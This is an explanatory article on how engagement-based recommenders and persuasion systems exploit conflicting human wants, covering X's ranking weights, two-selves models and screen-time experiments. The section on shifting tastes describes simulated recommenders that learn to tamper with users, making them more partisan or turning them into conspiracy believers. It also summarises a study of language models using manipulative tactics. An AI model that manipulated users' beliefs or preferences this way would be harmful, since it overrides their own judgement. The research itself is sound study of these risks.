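# How recommender and persuasion algorithms exploit conflicting human wants, and how large the effects are

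## Conflicting wants, ranking algorithms and how influence is measured

Recommender systems are programs that choose which posts, videos or products each user sees, and in what order. Most learn from users' behaviour. Suppose a person opens a video app to watch one clip, watches twenty, and goes to bed wishing they had stopped after the first. The app's logs record the twenty completed views but not the regret. A system that learns from those logs will count all twenty views as successes and recommend similar clips the next day.

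*Engagement* is measured behaviour such as clicks, replies, watch time and session length. Economists have long treated behaviour as evidence of what people want, and they call a want inferred from behaviour a *revealed preference*. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked to reflect. A person has *inconsistent preferences* when the choice they make in the moment differs from the one they endorse on reflection.

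Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the conflict between impulse and reflection with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them without much thought. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping that somebody will move it to another table. The host's inference might have been right if the bowl had held salad. Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive decision-maker within a person *system 1* and the reflective one *system 2*, and they use both to model engagement. One common source of the conflict is *present bias*, the habit of giving immediate rewards more weight than one's earlier or later self would want.

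They also treat the wants of system 2 as the person's actual preferences. This choice is disputable. Somebody who says in a survey that they want more documentaries and fewer football clips may be describing the person they would like to be.

Two other tendencies affect choices without any temptation. The *default effect* is the tendency to stay with whichever option applies if one does nothing. For example, an employer that enrols new staff in a workplace pension unless they opt out ends up with more savers than one that asks them to sign up for the same plan. The *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by how the same options are described. In a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. Most respondents preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of them to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving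 everyone. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would certainly die, most preferred the gamble.

The pension saver and the respondent may regret nothing, but like the guest at the party, they made a choice that depended on something they would not offer as a reason for it. Whoever sets the default, writes the wording or fills the bowl can therefore change the choice. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that benefits its operator by leading users in this way to choices they would not otherwise make. A familiar example is a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to a plane ticket.

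### How engagement-based ranking works

*Engagement-based ranking* orders items by how likely the user is predicted to engage with them. When someone opens a feed, the system first gathers candidates, a few thousand of them on X (formerly Twitter), according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the company's published code. For every candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, through about sixty separate predictions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

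score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first kind of action, w₁ is the weight the company gives that action, and so on through all n kinds. Actions that signal displeasure have negative weights.

Most large platforms use some version of this template, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* when Twitter first published its weights in 2023. Platforms differ in which actions they count and how much weight they give each one. In August 2026 X released a much fuller version of its code, including the weights in use. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, around 5 for a reply and around 20 for sharing a post by copying its link. The negative weights are larger in magnitude. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование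 ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the same release, gives −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post.

In this example, two posts compete for the attention of a user who cycles to work. One clearly explains how to fix a dripping tap, and the other taunts people who cycle to work. The posts and the probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's from August 2026.

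| Action | Weight | Tap: probability | Tap: points | Taunt: probability | Taunt: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 2% | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 | 6% | 0.3000 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.0100 | 1% | 0.0100 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.1% | 0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.3% | −0.1296 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 | 0.01% | −0.0234 |
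| **Score** | | | **0.0845** | | **0.1870** |

The taunt scores more than twice as high, although the user is five times less likely to like it and ten times more likely to report it. Most of its points come from replies, which the formula counts the same way whether the user writes to agree or to tell the author off. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, makes the same complaint about X's real feed in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). He says people engage sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, and platforms treat both as a desire to see more.

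X makes several adjustments after the sum. It multiplies the score of a post from an account that the user does not follow by 0.75, which would lower the taunt's score to 0.140 but leave it in first place. It also lowers the scores of second and third posts by the same author and reorders the results for variety. However, JOPR found that the weight on replies rises from 5 to 20 for original posts by an account that the user follows and that follows the user back. If the tap post came from such an account, its score would rise to 0.2345 and it would take first place.

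Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, explained that bonus in a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that the company knew people were seeing more of it because of their angry replies. Bier called the change a 15x boost, but the published configuration adds 15 points to a base of 5, which makes the total four times as large.

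These weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other users have done. A claim that spread quickly in August 2026, that one report cancels 468 likes because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, was therefore mistaken. Antipov explains that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so reports would barely affect the score without a large weight. Doubling the score also does not necessarily double the audience. Narayanan warned in 2023 that reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, which nobody can determine from the formula.

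The weights also needed frequent changes, so Twitter kept its 2023 weights in a file separate from the main code. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026 and the weight on "not interested" had changed to −55.72.

X gives little weight to time spent looking at a post. Each second adds 0.004 points, so two minutes add about as much as a like predicted with certainty. Video services rely more on viewing time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm predicted how long users would watch a video, as well as whether they would like it or comment. The person with the twenty clips may have influenced the recommendations just by watching, without tapping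 anything.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that we should expect behavioural data to favour impulse over reflection. Emotional reactions come sooner and more often than considered ones, and they vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn these reactions best. What it then shows people shapes their next actions, which become its next training data. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how strong this bias is.

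To measure a ranking algorithm's influence, researchers usually compare the ranked feed with a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The chronological feed reflects whom the user decided to follow and doesn't use the algorithm's predictions. It is a convenient but imperfect baseline, because a user might sincerely prefer some of a followed account's posts to others and have no way to say so.

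### Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion

A feed changes what people see, but a salesman, an advertisement or a chatbot can also try to change what they think, and then the method of influence matters as much as the size of its effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines *persuasion* as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and distinguishes several kinds. *Rational persuasion* offers facts, reasons and evidence that the person can examine, and succeeds only if the case holds up. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by playing on a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. It includes deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs. *Nudging* changes the setting in which someone chooses, as when a canteen puts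 fruit at eye level, and *coercion* forcibly restricts the options.

An assistant could influence a woman's decision to renew her gym membership in several ways. If it shows her how often she went last year and what each visit cost, it is persuading her rationally. If it lists the renewal button first, it is nudging her. It manipulates her if it invents a deadline so that she won't stop to think, and coerces her if it locks her out of her medical records until she pays.

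Ranking algorithms don't fit neatly into this scheme. Putting one video above another offers no argument and removes no option, so it seems closest to a nudge. But if the order comes from a model that has learned what people cannot resist, it may bypass their judgement. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing or depreciating someone's reasoning, and it is hard to see how a weighted sum could do anything deliberately. Lerman likewise calls the mismatch functional and unintended, since the systems perform as designed. A looser definition, which requires only that the influence bypass or weaken reasoning, can cover software without settling whether software has intentions. The engineers and managers who choose the weights do have intentions, and once they know what a weight does, the stricter definition may apply too.

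Manipulation can also do harm in two ways that call for different evidence. *Process harm* is the attempt to get round a person's judgement, which injures them even if it fails. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. The woman suffers only process harm if she sees through the false deadline, or if she falls for it, renews, and turns out to love the gym.

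Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by how often a model uses manipulative tactics and outcome harm, roughly, by how far people's beliefs and actions shift. They found that the frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict the size of the shift, so neither measure can replace the other. They acknowledge that the outcome measure also counts shifts caused by good arguments. The distinction between process and outcome also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

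### What a study can measure

Claims that an algorithm "influences people" run together at least four different outcomes.

*Time spent* is the easiest measure to record because platforms already log it. Milli and colleagues report that randomised experiments at Twitter showed engagement-based ranking made users stay longer than a chronological feed did. Longer sessions do not show whether users were glad of what they saw, so Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one collected from their own feeds.

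*A single choice* is one decision with a definite result, such as buying a ticket, accepting a tracking cookie or giving money to a campaign. It can shift a great deal without any change in the person's views, as when someone leaves a pre-ticked box ticked.

An *opinion* is what a person reports believing or favouring. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after they talked with an AI model, and then gave them chances to act on it, first by committing in principle and then with money. People can move ten points on such a scale without committing any money, so the ratings and the actions measure different things.

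*A lasting preference* is a change in what somebody wants that persists after the influence has stopped. Showing one requires measuring people again weeks or months later, with a comparison group, and few studies have the budget for that. Lasting changes can also undermine the usual check on a feed, which is to ask users what they want on reflection. If a year of using the feed has altered what they want on reflection, their answers are no longer an independent standard, and a user who is content with the feed may be well served or may have been changed to suit it.

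### Reading the size of an effect

A hypothetical experiment can illustrate the four units in which studies report their results. A video app randomly assigns 1,000 users to a chronological feed and 1,000 to its usual ranked feed. After a month, it compares the minutes each group watched per day and the share of each group that signed up for a paid trial.

| | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
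| Users assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average minutes per day | 60 | 52 |
| Standard deviation of minutes | 40 | 40 |
| Signed up for the paid trial | 25% | 20% |

The chronological group watched 8 minutes less. To compare that with effects on outcomes such as anger or political attitudes, researchers divide the difference by the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely individuals normally differ from one another. With an SD of 40 minutes, the effect is a reduction of 0.2 SD. If minutes followed a bell curve, a reduction of that size would move the average user from the middle of the ranked group to about its 42nd percentile. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't measure importance. The figure also depends on the spread. If users had been more alike, with an SD of 20 minutes, the same 8 minutes would have been an effect of 0.4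 SD. The result can therefore change with the group whose SD is used. Milli and colleagues, for example, divide by the SD found in the chronological timeline.

Sign-ups fell from 25% to 20%, a drop of 5 *percentage points* (pp). A newspaper could also correctly report a 20% drop, because 5 is a fifth of 25. With groups of this size, the margin of error from chance is about 3.7 points either way, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 8.7 points.

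Many papers give an *odds ratio* instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the ranked group they are 25 to 75, or 0.333, and in the chronological group 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.75, where 1 would mean no difference. The probability fell by only 20%, but people often misread this odds ratio as "25% less likely". The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities for rare events, but the two differ widely for common ones. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% has an odds ratio of 4, although the probability has less than doubled.

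Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people assigned to the chronological feed disliked it and switched back on the first day. The figures above still count them in the chronological group, so each figure is an *intention-to-treat effect*. Dropping the 200 would be a mistake, because they are probably the people most attached to the ranked feed. Without them, we would be comparing lighter users with a control group that still included its heavy users.

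Keeping the 200 people who switched back in the analysis preserves the fair comparison but dilutes the measured effect. If being assigned the chronological feed had no effect on those 200, and nobody in the other group changed feeds, then the 800 who stayed must account for the whole difference. Their average effect is 8 divided by 0.8, or 10 minutes a day, and 6.25 percentage points in sign-ups. The 8-minute figure is more relevant to a regulator asking what would happen if apps had to assign users a chronological feed but let them switch back, while the 10-minute figure is a better guide to how the ranked feed affects a person who would otherwise go without it.

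## Models of how maximising engagement can leave users worse off

The host who refilled the chip bowl wanted to please the guest but misread what the guest was doing. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a feed that makes the same mistake. In their model, users' wants are fixed, and a platform that cares only about users' welfare can still serve them badly. Other researchers have modelled users who try to correct the platform's mistake, and systems that raise engagement by changing what users want.

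### One session, two decision-makers

In the model, a user scrolls through a stream of items such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to system 2, the reflective decision-maker. It also takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth W, so the net gain is v − W. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. Kleinberg and colleagues call q the *span* of the content, which is high for a documentary series and low for a weather forecast.

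Kleinberg and colleagues represent System 1, the impulsive decision-maker, with a single number, p. This is the probability that an item grips the user so well that they go on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call it *moreishness*, after the British word for snacks that are hard to stop eating. System 2 can end the session only after an item that fails to grip the user.

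A session therefore has two phases. While system 2 still wants content, the user sees a first item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. These add up to an average of 1/(1−q) items. Once system 2 has had enough, the user sees one surplus item with probability p, another with probability p², and so on, which adds p/(1−p) items. The expected length of the session is

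length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Each item in the first phase brings a net gain of v − W. Each surplus item costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and gives up the alternative. The expected utility, as system 2 judges it, is

utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If this is negative, the user never opens the app, and session length and utility are both zero. System 2 decides whether to open the app, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it correctly predicts the part of the session it will not control.

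The table works through six feeds with W = 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fairly moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| At the limit | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Longer span | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

In the first four rows, only moreishness changes. Sessions double in length while utility falls from 5 to 0, and the user quits if p rises any further. A company tracking session length would see steady growth and then a sudden collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this pattern with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who were often among the heaviest users. They also prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the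 user with zero utility, as in the fourth row.

Users also stay for 10 items on the "longer span" feed, but they gain 10 from it. Average session length is the same for this feed and the one at the limit, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The padded feed shows that engagement can be misleading even when impulse plays no part. It resembles a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The user stays twice as long as on the first feed but gains less than half as much. According to a theorem in the paper, the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best content available only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value per item.

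In this model, users who expect a loss stay away, so utility never falls below zero. "Worse off" therefore means worse off than with a better feed, not worse off than without the app. This result depends on the user's foresight. Someone who believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 opens the app expecting to gain 1, sits through nine surplus items instead of four, and loses 4. Utility can also fall below zero when a session starts without a decision, as when a friend's message contains a video that leads to others.

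### Why good intentions are not enough

A platform can choose features that it observes, such as topic, length or format, but it cannot set v, q and p directly. Each choice of features corresponds to some combination of these three hidden numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the *content manifold*. The platform moves around on this manifold by trying changes and keeping those that lengthen sessions.

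If nothing on offer is very moreish and all items have about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly as much utility as they could get. An example is a host who keeps refilling a bowl of salad.

Usually, though, changing the content alters several of the numbers together. Suppose that gripping videos are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, with q = 0.8 and W = 1 as before. Making the feed more gripping then helps users at first, and their utility peaks at about 6.5, when p is about 0.55 and sessions last about 6 items. A platform maximising session length would raise p further, to about 0.9, where sessions last 14.5 items and utility is zero. Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake, because utility is only 5 at p = 0.

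Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to maximise users' utility but can observe only their behaviour, so the harm in their model doesn't depend on greed. A volunteer who wrote a browser extension to re-rank posts by the user's past activity would face the same problem. The profit motive may well make matters worse on real platforms, but a company that gave up advertising and kept its engagement targets could end up with the same feed.

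The model also covers some interface choices. A feed that mixes several kinds of content behaves like a feed of a single kind with the weighted average of their v, q and p. We can treat a reminder to take a break as an item that has no value (v = 0), doesn't tempt anyone to keep scrolling (p = 0) and leaves the wish for content unsatisfied (q = 1). Replacing one item in ten of the very moreish feed with such reminders shortens the average session from 9 items to about 8.1, counting the reminders, and raises utility from 1 to about 1.9. On the feed that is not moreish, the same change lowers utility from 5 to about 4.4.

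In an extension of the model, users pick their next video from a set of thumbnails. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering system 1, a screen of ten will trigger it 65% of the time. More thumbnails also improve the best option available to system 2. A platform that chooses the number of thumbnails by testing engagement will tend to show too many, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which users with more options become choosier, watch less and benefit more.

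### Training the feed by refusing it

The users in that model can only open the app or stay away, but many real users try to train their feeds by skipping things that tempt them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort.

One of Shirali's examples is a person who plays music while working. Calm music suits the work, but a favourite singer's songs are distracting and keep the person listening longer. The service maximises listening time and has no information about what kind of listener this is. If most listeners are happy with the singer's songs, it will start with those. In Shirali's model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 determines how long the engagement lasts. The listener can reveal the preference for calm music only by refusing the singer's songs, which means giving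 up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

Let r(a) be the reward from the singer and r(b) the larger reward from calm music. The listener values each later recommendation at a fraction γ of the one before it. Accepting the singer every time brings r(a) + γr(a) + γ²r(a) + …, or r(a)/(1−γ). Refusing the first song brings nothing now and calm music from then on, which is worth γr(b)/(1−γ). Refusal pays if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b). Shirali expresses this in terms of the listener's planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), which must exceed

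r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the listener must plan more than 5 recommendations ahead. This threshold rises to 10 if the singer is worth 9 and falls to 1.25 if the singer is worth 2. Temptations nearly as good as the alternative therefore take the most patience to train away, though the listener also loses the least by putting up with them.

Listeners with shorter time horizons accept whatever the service offers, and it keeps offering it. This is bad for people with a strong present bias, who are the most prone to temptation and the least likely to find resisting worthwhile.

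If enough other users share the listener's taste and are willing to skip some of the tempting songs, the service will recommend calm music from the start. A button for signalling disinterest, similar to X's "not interested" option, also helps, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music does, the rewards are 10 and 8, and pressing the button subtracts 1 from the listener's reward. The button then reduces the horizon needed from 5 to 3.5, because the listener can play some of the singer's songs and still signal a preference for calm music.

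Shirali's results are purely theoretical. He assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how every type of user behaves. He also treats a run of autoplayed songs as one engagement, so the listener can refuse only at the start of a run. Even under these favourable assumptions, users have to correct the feed themselves.

### When the feed changes what people want

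A system that plans over many steps could also increase engagement by changing its users' tastes. Some recommender systems use *reinforcement learning*, a method that finds by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. If devoted football fans click more reliably than people with broad interests, such a system may learn to show football to people who don't yet care for it, even if no engineer planned this. It would lose a few clicks at first but gain more later as some of those people became fans.

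*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon. *Auto-induced distributional shift* happens when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better, by making its users more predictable, or by driving the unpredictable ones away. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prompts a driver to brake and the predicted crash doesn't happen.

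An incentive to cause a shift is *present* if the shift would improve performance. A present incentive is *revealed* if the learning method would pick up on it given unlimited training, and *hidden* otherwise. A system may still fail to *pursue* a revealed incentive because it lacks data or capacity.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by one point. Learners set to maximise only the current reward almost never cooperated, as intended. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These learners often cooperated, even though each was still set to maximise only its current reward. A company that keeps whichever version of its algorithm scores best over several weeks may be running a similar selection without realising it.

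Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which seeing a story at the top of the page always increased a user's interest in its topic. The same method of copying the best learners made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. They stress that interests shift in this environment "by construction", and that they tested whether a change of training method could increase the shift. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, prevented the problem in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

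*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-sighted recommenders on the same simulated users. These users could drift towards tastes that made their choices less random and so easier to satisfy. It scored the items users chose in three ways: by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. A third recommender also planned ahead, but was trained to do well on all three scores.

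| Scored by | One step ahead | Many steps ahead | Many steps, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead raised engagement by about 30%, but the result had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The one-step system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. The third system largely avoided the harm, but its engagement was about 30% lower than that of the system that planned ahead, a loss large enough for a business to notice.

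Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a more disturbing strategy, in which a recommender system made users more partisan and so got more clicks from them. The system recommended 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Citing studies of social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the simulated users to become more partisan whenever they saw articles from the opposing side. The system first tested the user's leanings, mainly with left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked but which made the user more partisan. For the second half of the session, it showed mostly left-wing articles,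 which the user was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use the strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their tastes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. Tampering is *learnable* if a system could increase its reward by influencing users' tastes. A system *exploits* tampering if it makes a recommendation that it wouldn't have made if its recommendations had no effect on those tastes. They argue that tampering is learnable for most leading designs that use reinforcement learning, but they demonstrate exploitation only in their simulation.

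In the same simulation, a simple rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as many clicks as the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as another reason for concern, because training repeatedly settled on tampering even though a safer policy was available. It also means that a company in this position would lose little by forbidding tampering.

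All this evidence about shifting tastes comes from simulated users whom the researchers made easy to change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which the system would act on its incentive to change users' tastes, and they wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Real tastes may be harder to change, and a real system may find easier ways to earn clicks.

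Making systems short-sighted would not remove the problem. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one loses the system 100 points, based on what Bob wants at the time, and each later one earns 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore make him a believer. They prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system with a long enough horizon will permanently change the user if doing so allows a higher average reward than any policy that leaves the user alone. But a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, which earns a click today and reduces trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

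### Whose preferences count

Bob the believer is satisfied with his feed, and only his earlier self would object to it. When wants can change like this, someone has to decide which ones the feed should serve. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping wants fixed and treating those of system 2 as the person's own.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible answers and found faults in all of them. A system that serves the preferences a person has at each moment converts Bob. Serving the preferences they end up with is worse still, because any influence counts as a success if the person finally approves of it. Serving the original preferences can lock people into views they would have outgrown, as when a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging the unhealthy thinking habits its user endorsed on the first day. One cautious rule permits a policy only if every self the person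 could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, but in Bob's case the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

Another answer is to treat one set of preferences as correct, as Kleinberg and colleagues do with system 2. Carroll, Foote and colleagues object that this "requires normative choice", meaning a value judgement that cannot be derived from the mathematics. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a pupil who hates the first piano lessons and later loves to play, and most people would approve of that influence.

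The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a more basic objection in 2016. They argued that economists who correct people's choices for error imagine a rational agent with consistent preferences inside each person, and that psychology gives little reason to believe such an agent exists. A guest at the party with perfect self-control might still want a few chips when the bowl is close and none when it is across the room, without making any mistake. If so, there may be no fact about how many chips the guest really wants. In the same way, v might depend on whether somebody asks the user at midnight or the next morning.

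One reply to the objection from psychology is that the model needs no inner agent. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they use "system 1" and "system 2" as evocative labels and do not rely on the psychological theory behind them. They also say they take the perspective of the long-run self. This answers the objection, but it means the long-run self is a standard they chose rather than discovered.

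People also apply this standard to themselves when they set time limits or delete apps, which supports using it. These acts are better evidence of what people want than survey answers, because people give something up to do them. But they still reflect what a person wants at one moment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Her first instruction does not settle whether the assistant should obey the second.

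In many cases, a person's preferences at different times mostly agree. The person who watched twenty clips wanted one beforehand and regretted the rest at bedtime. If they still regret them a week later, only their preference while scrolling differs, and it hardly matters which of the others we use. The person who asks for documentaries and watches football is a harder case. The objection also doesn't support maximising engagement, because if people have no stable preferences underlying their behaviour, clicks can't reveal them either.

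### What evidence could settle

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two feeds can each hold users for ten items even though one is worth 10 to them and the other is worth nothing, so long sessions don't prove that users are satisfied. The example doesn't show which feed TikTok or X resembles. Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate v, q or p for any platform, and their model leaves out habits that build up over time.

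The model can guide measurement. A platform could ask people how long they meant to stay. If they meant to see 5 items and saw 9, the 4 extra items imply a moreishness of 0.8. Experiments on self-control can estimate how much use is unwanted in this sense, and audits can check whether users want what their feeds show them. A platform could also survey people after sessions of different lengths. Where p is greater than q, utility falls as sessions grow longer, at least beyond some point, and where q is greater, it rises. The platform could count returning visitors as well as minutes, since a change that lengthens sessions but drives people away is probably bad. If autoplay increased the viewing of celebrity gossip far more than that of science videos, gossip would probably be the more moreish, though this inference depends on an assumption about how autoplay works that the data alone cannot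 confirm.

To detect changes in taste, researchers would have to randomly assign people to recommenders with long or short horizons, then measure what they want some weeks after the recommendations stop.

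## Experiments on how much screen time people do not want

An experiment can offer people a way to limit their own screen time and record whether they use it, which gives evidence about unwanted use that a platform's logs can't provide. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) did this with about 2,000 American adults and estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. About half of that figure comes directly from the experiment, and the rest from a model of how habits build up.

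The three economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. *Habit formation* means use today increases the desire for use tomorrow, which can be harmless, as when someone practises an instrument. People have *self-control problems* if they use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance, like the user in the two-selves model who watches surplus videos.

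### A payment and a time limit

In spring 2020 the researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The analysis covers 1,933 people and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these apps combined.

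A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks, up to $150. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than participants without the offer, a reduction of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues attribute the remaining reduction to weaker habits, since the participants no longer had a financial reason to hold back.

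A separate random draw gave 60% of participants a tool for limiting their own use. They could set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect only the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most users either had to wait 2 to 20 minutes to extend the limit or could not extend it at all. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 89% of those with the tool at some point set one strict enough to cut into their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

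The lasting effect of the payments is evidence of habit, because people without habits would have gone back to their old level of use as soon as the money stopped, even if they had poor self-control. People with perfect self-control would have no reason to want the limits, however strong their habits, so the limits' popularity is evidence of self-control problems. Participants also gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

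Participants offered the payment learned of it three weeks before it began. Cutting down early would have made the later reduction easier, but they barely did so, even though they predicted the later effects well. Participants with neither the payment nor the tool also underestimated their future use of the apps by about 6 minutes a day, even after being reminded of their recent use.

### How 22 minutes becomes 31%

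In the model, past use builds up a stock of habit, s. If x is daily use in one three-week period, the stock in the next period is

next s = ρ(s + x)

Here ρ is the share of the stock that survives from one period to the next, and each minute of stock adds λ minutes to daily use. A reduction of 55.9 minutes during the payment period should therefore leave a reduction of λρ × 55.9 minutes in the next period. The measured reductions were 19.2 minutes in that period and 12.3 minutes in the one after. The only values that fit both measurements are a ρ of about 0.30 and a λ of about 1.15.

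Allcott and colleagues then assume that the limits removed all of the participants' self-control problems and nothing else. In the first three weeks, before habits had time to adjust, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. If people kept this up, their habits would weaken and their use would fall further. According to the model, each minute of permanent reduction eventually weakens habits enough to remove another λρ/(1−ρ), or 0.49, minutes. That reduction weakens habits again, and so on:

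1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … = 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96

Multiplying 24.3 minutes by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

The habit multiplier is the weakest part of the calculation. The 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from 0.11 to 0.49. With the other measurements unchanged, those two values would give long-run effects of about 39 and 75 minutes, or 26% and 49% of use. The effect of the limits also shrank slightly during the experiment, to 19 minutes a day in the final week, whereas the model implies it should have grown to about 41 minutes a day in the last three weeks.

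Allcott and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this tension. Habits may respond differently to payments than to limits, in which case the multiplier may not apply and 31% could be too high. Or people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, which would hide the weakening of their habits. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The 16% figure is the measured effect of the tool, while 31% is a projection of what would happen if self-control problems disappeared for good. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger projections.

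Participants also vary widely around the average. Self-control problems account for more than 100 minutes a day for 13% of participants and less than 10 minutes for about a quarter, according to the model's estimates.

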